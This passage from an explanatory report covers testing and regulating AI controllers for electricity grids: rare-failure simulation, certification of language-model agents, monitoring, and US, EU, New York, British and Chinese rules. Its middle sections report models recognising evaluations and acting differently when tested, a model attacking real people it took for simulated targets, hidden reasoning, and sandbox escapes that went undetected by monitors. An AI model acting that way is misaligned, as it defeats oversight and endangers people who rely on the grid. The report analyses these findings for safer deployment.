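Here m is the number of tests from each day and ρ is the correlation between them. For example, 300,000 decisions from 1,042 simulated days of 288 decisions each, with a correlation of 0.1, are equivalent to only about 10,000 independent tests. This raises the bound from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 3,400. Testers therefore learn more from new days, networks and faults than from more decisions on the same day.

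### Searching for rare failures

Ordinary simulation wastes most of its runs on conditions that any controller can handle. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the tests and then corrects for having done so:

estimated breach rate = (1/n) Σ Iᵢ × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

Iᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a breach and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the scenario in test i, xᵢ, occurring on the real grid, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the tests.

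Suppose one outage is present in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, and the controller breaches a limit in a tenth of those cases. In 300,000 ordinary tests, the outage would appear about 30 times and cause about three breaches. If testers include the outage in every run, 3,000 runs would produce about 300 breaches. Multiplying each breach by 1/10,000, the outage's actual frequency, gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000 with a hundredth of the runs and much less random error.

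If the controller passes all 3,000 runs, its breach rate after this outage is below 1 in 1,000, so the outage adds less than 1 breach per 10 million decisions. Ordinary testing would need 30 million runs to show the same.

This result depends on the assumed probability of the outage. If storms make the outage ten times more common, the risk from it is ten times higher. The result also covers only the outage that testers chose. The other 9,999 in 10,000 decisions still need evidence, and if that evidence comes from random tests, the 3/n rule still applies. Targeted simulation can therefore show that a known danger is small, but to conclude that the total risk is small, engineers also need a separate reason to trust the controller in ordinary conditions, such as wide margins and an independent filter.

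Splitting is useful when engineers don't know which faults are dangerous. The simulator runs until a line reaches, say, 90% of its limit, then copies that state many times and continues each copy with different random demand and faults. Suppose 2% of runs reach 90%, 2% of the continuations reach 97%, and 2.5% of those exceed the limit. The breach rate is then:

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.025 = 1 in 100,000

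With 2,000 runs at each step, 6,000 in all, the typical error of this estimate is about a quarter of its value. The method assumes that danger builds up in a way the simulator can measure, which is reasonable for a line that heats up over an afternoon but not for data centres that disconnect together within seconds of a fault.

Both methods also rely on the simulator being accurate in extreme conditions, for which utilities have the fewest recordings. Engineers should check the simulator against every large disturbance they have recorded, and repeat the tests with different assumptions about how equipment behaves.

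### Why language-model agents are harder to certify

A language-model agent may give different answers to the same input, whereas a conventional optimiser normally gives the same one. Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues list several causes besides the random choice of words: updates to a model that the vendor hosts, the timing of tool calls, and the way the agent recovers from simulator errors. They treat a result as reproducible if the success rates and other scores stay stable over repeated runs, even when the agent's steps differ. Testers therefore have to run each scenario many times. If they run each one only once, an agent that fails 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all of 20 scenarios.

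An agent that reads operators' notes, emails and equipment manuals also has a much wider range of possible inputs than a voltage controller, which receives a fixed list of numbers whose extremes engineers can test. The text the agent reads can vary without limit, and an attacker may have hidden false instructions in it.

Some models also recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. This doesn't mean that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and the study didn't test grid control. However, a simulated grid with a dramatic temptation to break a limit could easily raise the same suspicion.

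Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Utilities would need that information, because an agent's suspicion causes no problem for a test if the agent acts the same anyway.

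Suppose an agent breaches limits in 0.1% of the cases it believes are tests and 2% of the cases it believes are real. If it correctly identifies 95% of tests, testers will measure a breach rate of about 0.2%. If it also correctly identifies 95% of live cases, its breach rate on the grid will be about 1.9%, almost ten times higher. Running 300,000 more tests of the same kind would make the testers' estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the live rate.

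An agent can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident at AISI in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the evaluation, and its justifications were invalid. They found similar results in other companies' models and recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Utilities should likewise treat it as a serious fault if an agent under test opens a line that feeds a hospital because it believes the hospital is simulated.

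Testers can measure whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test by running each scenario in two versions. One contains obvious signs of a test, such as round numbers and the name of a standard test grid, and the other uses realistic names and noisy data. If the agent breaches no safety margins in 200 obvious tests but six in 200 realistic ones, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 3% of the time. Finding no difference would be weak evidence that suspicion has no effect, since the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

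The best protection is a system whose safety doesn't depend on the agent's assumptions. A mandatory filter with its own data checks simulated and real commands against the same limits.

### What live data and monitoring can add

Shadow mode exposes the controller to real measurement errors, bursts of alarms and a year of actual weather, so it is useful for measuring false alarms and response times. The controller is also less likely to suspect a test, because most of what it sees is real. But if it orders a plant to cut output by 5 megawatts and the next reading shows no change, it could infer that nobody carries out its orders. Testers can make this less likely by starting each decision in a fresh session with no record of earlier orders.

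For the same reason, shadow mode can't show how the controller handles the results of its own actions. If it proposes one action and operators take another, only a network twin can estimate what the proposal would have done. The operators' choice isn't necessarily right. If the controller disagrees with them on 2% of a year's decisions, engineers would have about 2,100 cases to review. That would take 350 hours at ten minutes each, so they should review every predicted breach and a random sample of the rest.

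Even a full year in shadow mode includes few rare events. If none of the year's 105,000 decisions led to a predicted breach, the 95% upper bound on the breach rate would be about 1 in 35,000 decisions, assuming the decisions were independent. They aren't, so the actual bound is weaker.

After deployment, monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that a monitor can detect mistakes or unauthorised actions and trigger automatic safeguards or human review. It names critical infrastructure as a setting where agents may work.

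Relying on another AI to read the agent's actions and written reasoning is increasingly risky. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes. An agent's written reasoning may therefore leave out much of what led to a decision.

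In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

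A change in output or an open switch shows up in physical measurements, so a monitor can compare each command with the measured result without interpreting the agent's reasons. The monitor should also track how often the filter blocks a proposal. If that rate rises from 2 in 1,000 to 6 in 1,000, the controller or the grid has probably changed, even if no unsafe command has got through. These checks work best when the agent can issue only a few commands and has no general access to the control room's computers.

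### What should trigger a retest

A test result applies to one version of the controller, with particular tools and data, on a particular grid. The utility should list in advance which changes would invalidate the result.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model, its training or the vendor's hosted version | All stages, starting with replay |
| Instructions, tools or data feeds | Behavioural tests, then shadow mode |
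| Lines, large plants or data centres | Simulation on an updated network twin, including lost lines |
| Firmware or protection settings | Hardware in the loop |
| Prices, penalties or market rules | Profit and reserve tests |
| Operators' screens, staffing or workload | Tests with slow and mistaken operators, then the advice stage |

A breach, a near miss or an unexplained rise in blocked proposals should also lead to a retest. The utility should add the event to its replay collection, so that later versions have to handle it too.

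A vendor can change a hosted language model without the utility noticing, so the contract should fix the version, and the filter should reject commands from any version that hasn't passed testing. The utility can also run the same 200 secret test cases every night. If about two normally fail and nine fail one night, the agent should lose live control until staff find the cause, because that many failures would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 nights.

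## What grid rules and AI laws require

The law requires few of the tests that a careful utility would run on a controller. As of late 2026, most of the binding rules for an AI on the grid are older rules about the grid itself. Newer AI rules mostly require companies to file reports or don't apply yet, and much of the rest is advice.

### US standards bind the company, whatever software it uses

NERC's reliability standards, which FERC approves in the US, are mandatory for the owners, operators and users of the main power grid. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the Energy Department in April 2024, reports over 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards. Each company must keep evidence that it complies.

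If a company's AI pushes a line past its limit, the company is as responsible as if a dispatcher had done it by hand. Australian regulators treated Hornsdale the same way. Tesla installed the firmware that weakened the response of Hornsdale's battery, but a court penalised Hornsdale, which had offered the service.

Neither NERC nor FERC appears to have adopted a mandatory standard specifically for AI in control rooms. NERC stated its view that operators should have the final input in a non-binding white paper. In its 2024 comments, NERC supported wider use of AI and gave a preliminary list of possible uses, including dispatch, voltage control and restoration. The list is weak evidence that AI is ready for these jobs, because NERC drew it partly from a 2016 slide presentation and partly from AI-generated material.

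NERC also suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. That would help with staff shortages, but less experienced operators will probably catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, which makes their final say a weaker safeguard.

The federal standards don't cover the local network, because the law's definition of the bulk power system excludes equipment used for local distribution. A US utility that installed restoration software like Shenzhen's on its neighbourhood circuits would mainly answer to its state regulator for how the software behaved.

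### Advice on AI in control systems

On December 3, 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The voluntary guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use makes sense, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

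Its list of risks covers many of the problems in earlier sections, including models that become less accurate as conditions change, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who lose the skill to run equipment manually. According to CISA, companies typically use predictive models near the equipment and language models in business systems, sometimes on data exported from the control network. A language model that helps restore circuits, as in Shenzhen, is far from typical.

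Equipment suppliers have proposed a stricter rule that would bar generative AI from acting alone in any control system where a failure could do great harm, but would still let it advise a person who makes the decision. The proposal appears in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group convened by the International Society of Automation, with research by Tim Roxey, a former chief security officer at NERC. The briefing isn't the society's official position.

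The suppliers draw the line there because a generative model can give different answers to the same input, which makes it harder to test. But a rule based only on repeatability would allow dangerous programs that always give the same answer. An optimiser with a wrong line rating will overload the line every time the same conditions occur, and a trained bidding program with fixed settings can sell capacity promised as reserve just as consistently.

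The briefing's stronger idea comes from engineers working on nuclear plants in the 1990s, who found that digital control software was too large to verify completely. For some very high-impact systems, they enclosed the software in a simpler logic device that they could test fully. A safety filter around a grid controller follows the same principle.

As suppliers point out, regulators usually have authority over the companies that own and run equipment, not those that sell it. A utility that wants a vendor to keep logs or announce updates therefore has to require this in the contract.

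### State inquiries and Montana's law

New York has gone furthest in finding out what AI its utilities use. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reported on a September 17, 2026, order from the state's Public Service Commission. The order opens an inquiry, so the risks it lists are the commission's initial concerns and not findings about any utility, despite the word "audits" in the headline.

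New York's electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days, until mid-November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it. The state commission will compare those policies with accepted frameworks for governing AI. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the commission's concerns include invented answers, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which is close to distribution shift. Utilities must also report twice a year and state whether each system uses classical machine learning or generative AI (Afreen, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

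Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early. National Grid said it was reviewing the inquiry and would provide the inventory, and pointed to its existing policies. Neither utility mentioned AI that dispatches power in its first reply.

The order defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. The definition doesn't mention learning, so it could cover a conventional dispatch optimiser. That breadth is useful for an inventory, because the optimiser has more control over the grid than most learned systems, but it would make the definition a poor basis for a ban or a licensing rule.

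An inventory can still omit the most important facts about a system. For example, the entry "machine learning, battery operation" doesn't show whether the program maximises profit or whether anyone can overrule it. On October 13, 2026, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator to make companies report each system's objectives and level of human oversight, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe*. They want the review to cover grid operations and outside vendors. The petition creates no duties unless the regulator acts on it.

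Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 already requires anyone who deploys an AI that controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The duty begins after deployment, and the law does not require the AI to pass any test.

### When the EU treats grid AI as high-risk

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity. The Act, in the version reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component as a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

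The European Commission's draft guidelines interpret that definition narrowly, although its second half could cover much dispatch software, since a controller that overloads a line can start a fire. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the AI must directly protect the infrastructure, and software that only optimises cost or performance doesn't count. The government must also have designated the company using it as a critical entity, so the same program can be high-risk at one utility and not at another.

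European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, shows where the Commission would draw the line.

| Use of AI in electricity supply | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No |
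| Warning the control centre of a likely outage | No |
| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No |
| Forecasting imbalances, for example every 15 minutes, with a person supervising | No |

The first and third rows could describe the same software. The Commission reasons that a false outage warning doesn't cause an outage. That is true, but a missed warning can let one happen. An alarm filter like Shenzhen's does the most harm when it removes a genuine alarm.

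In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect the grid's stability, but it does not class such forecasts as high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. Oddly, this means that a learned safety filter would probably be high-risk, because its purpose is protection, while the profit-seeking controller it restrains might not be. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the Act.

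The Act divides the duties for a high-risk system between the provider that develops it and the deployer that uses it. A utility that builds its own controller is both provider and deployer.

- **Risk management:** the provider has to identify foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and test it against measures chosen beforehand.
- **Human oversight:** the provider has to design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it, and stay alert to automation bias. The deployer has to assign trained people to do so.
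- **Logging:** the system has to record events automatically, and the deployer has to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

No regulator has to approve the system first. For critical infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products.

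Most systems already in use on the 2027 date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to make theirs comply. A private utility that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years, and would have a reason to delay a redesign that made the controller safer.

### Britain and China

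In May 2025, Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. It describes good practice in governance, risk management and staff skills. Binding duties still come from companies' licences and general safety law, so the position is similar to that in the US.

China's main policy on AI in energy, from September 2025, mostly promotes its use. The national planning and energy agencies aim to have at least five specialised large models in deep use across industries such as power grids, coal and oil by 2027. Separate, binding security rules require power companies to isolate their control networks from other networks. These rules limit how an AI can connect to the equipment, but they don't cover how it should weigh cost against a line's rating.

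### Who answers when a line overloads

Suppose the direct line in the triangle grid is out of service. An AI recommends sending 80 megawatts through C, an operator approves at 3:04, and at 3:20 a line on that route overheats and fails. The line's true emergency limit was 64 megawatts.

Three mistakes could have led to this. The owner's records may have listed the rating as 80. The AI may have misread correct records. Or the AI may have displayed the correct rating with a warning, and the operator approved anyway.

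In the US, the line's owner would be responsible for a wrong rating, because owners have to keep their ratings accurate. The company running the grid would be responsible for the other two mistakes. Approving the action doesn't make the operator personally responsible, since the standards bind companies, though the employer could still discipline the operator. The vendor would normally owe the utility only what their contract provides.

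In the EU, the high-risk duties might not apply to this event even after December 2027, because the AI only made a recommendation that a person checked. If they did apply, the provider would have to report any serious incident, which the Act defines to include a death, serious harm to property, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A brief overload that damaged nothing would not qualify. A day-long blackout might not count as irreversible, but it would qualify if it caused any deaths.

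A resident hurt in a fire could bring a separate claim against the AI's developer under new EU product-liability rules if the software was defective. The rules, which cover software, apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. The utility couldn't use them to recover the cost of its own line.

To tell the three mistakes apart, investigators would need more than the recommendation and the approval.

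| Record | What it would settle | How a utility can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| The rating on file at 3:04, with its source | Whether the owner supplied a wrong figure | A later correction overwrites it |
| The AI's version, instructions, inputs and tool results | Whether the AI misread a correct rating | The vendor replaces a hosted model |
| What the operator saw, and any alarms the AI had removed | Whether the operator could have noticed | The system saves the advice but not the screen |
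| The safety filter's calculation and the data it used | Whether the filter shared the error | The filter stores only "pass" |
| The times of the approval and command, and the measured flow | Whether anyone could still have acted | Clocks on different systems disagree |

NERC's requirement to keep evidence probably covers much of the first and last rows. No US rule appears to specifically require a grid company to keep everything in the other three. CISA warns that a robust record of an AI's decisions may be hard to produce even where a regulator requires one. The expert who spoke to Wilden described the same problem, saying that most utilities could not reconstruct an AI's actions.

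The utility has to save the original inputs and outputs when the AI gives its advice, because running the AI again can't fill a gap in the record. A language model might give different advice the second time, and matching advice wouldn't prove that it had the same data the first time.

If each five-minute decision needs 5 megabytes, a year of records takes about 530 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Keeping the records long enough is harder to guarantee. The court ruled on Hornsdale more than two and a half years after the battery fell short. A utility that deleted its logs after the EU's minimum of six months would no longer have had them by then.

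### Approval beforehand or penalties afterwards

Supporters of the existing standards can point out that these standards work without anyone having to define AI. The Australian regulator didn't need a law on firmware to act against Hornsdale. Requiring a regulator's approval can also delay repairs. If a fault in a controller causes one breach a month and the regulator takes three months to approve the corrected version, three more breaches will occur in the meantime. A licensing rule that used New York's definition of AI might also cover conventional optimisers that have been used to run markets for years.

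These are good arguments where breaches are frequent, visible and small enough for a company to pay for. They are weaker for rare disasters such as the Lahaina fire, because a penalty adds little deterrence when the damage already exceeds what a company can pay.

Standards for individual companies can also miss a fault that many of them share. Suppose 40 owners, all complying with every rule, each run a 50-megawatt battery with the same vendor's software on a grid that holds 1,000 megawatts of reserve. If an update stops all 40 batteries while they are discharging, the grid loses 2,000 megawatts, twice its reserve. No owner could have foreseen the combined loss by testing its own battery.

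Some in the industry also want clearer rules. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, a paper by suppliers, argues that the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest.

Regulators would do better to approve what a controller is allowed to do than to approve each version of its model. The Texas utility commission does something similar when it approves ERCOT's penalty prices without approving every change to the software. A regulator could approve the commands a controller may issue, the number of megawatts it may move, its safety filter and its fallback action. The utility could then update the model after its own tests and would need new approval only to widen those limits.

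Such approval is worth the delay when the AI acts too fast for an operator to intervene, or when one vendor's software controls more capacity than the grid holds in reserve. For AI that only advises, the existing standards are probably enough if the utility also has to keep the records listed in the table. The exception is a tool whose advice operators no longer really check. If operators miss most of the faulty proposals that the utility plants in training, the regulator should treat the tool as if it acted alone.
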